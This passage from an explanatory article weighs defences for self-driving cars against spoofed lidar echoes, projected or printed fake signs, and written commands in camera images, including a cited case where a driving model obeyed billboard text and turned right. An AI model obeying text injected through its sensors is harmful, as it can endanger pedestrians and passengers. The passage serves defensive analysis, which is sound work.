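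Some defences check the signal instead of judging whether the object is plausible. A lidar can vary its pulses unpredictably and reject echoes that don't match. This carries less risk for real people, because their reflections would match. However, Cao and colleagues warn that it makes the sensor more complex and may reduce its performance. They also suggest narrowing the angle from which the lidar accepts light, but this reduces its range and sensitivity, so the car could detect a distant pedestrian later.

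### Checking consistency over time

A car could ignore anything that appears for less than half a second. That would block many split-second signs and usually do little harm, because a real stop sign is visible for several seconds. It would not help against a projection or printed shirt that stays in view.

The same delay could be disastrous for people. In Santa Monica, the Waymo car slowed from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before it hit the girl. If it braked at 7 metres per second squared, slowing down took a little over 3.6 metres. With a half-second delay, the car would have travelled 3.8 metres at 17 mph before braking, so it would probably have hit her at nearly full speed. Uber's one-second delay in Tempe was also a check of this kind.

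A safer version would apply the delay only to signs and immediately start braking for a possible person. While the car slows, it can keep checking whether the figure changes shape and position as a solid body would.

### Checking context

A human driver ignores a stop sign in a hamburger advertisement because of where it is. GhostBusters reproduces part of that judgement, and a map of known signs could do the same. In one example from *If you're waiting for a sign... that might not be it!* (2026), an unprotected model told to drive ahead turned right because of the text on a billboard. In another, it drove on past a "Road Closed" sign. A defence that first checked whether each sign was relevant corrected both errors, but two examples can't show how often it would fail.

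Context is a much less reliable guide to whether a person is real than to whether a sign is, because people can appear anywhere, while signs stand in predictable places. A filter that learned where pedestrians usually appear might reject someone like Elaine Herzberg, who was walking a bicycle across a road at night, for the same reason that Uber's software did not assign people away from a crosswalk the goal of crossing. Unusual brightness is no better as a test, because road workers and cyclists wear reflective clothing to look bright.

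A car that ignored every stop sign worn or held by a person, or missing from its map, could drive towards children at a school crossing, where guards in the United States often hold up a stop sign. The car would have to distinguish a guard's sign from one printed on a shirt, and should stay ready to yield to the people in either case.

To defend against written commands, Burbano and colleagues suggest filtering text out of the images or training models to ignore it. But a car that ignored all text would also ignore a handwritten warning about a collapsed road. A better rule would let unverified text make the car more cautious but never less. The words "road closed" could make it slow down, but "proceed" could not cancel its decision to stop for a pedestrian. People could still use false warnings to delay the car.
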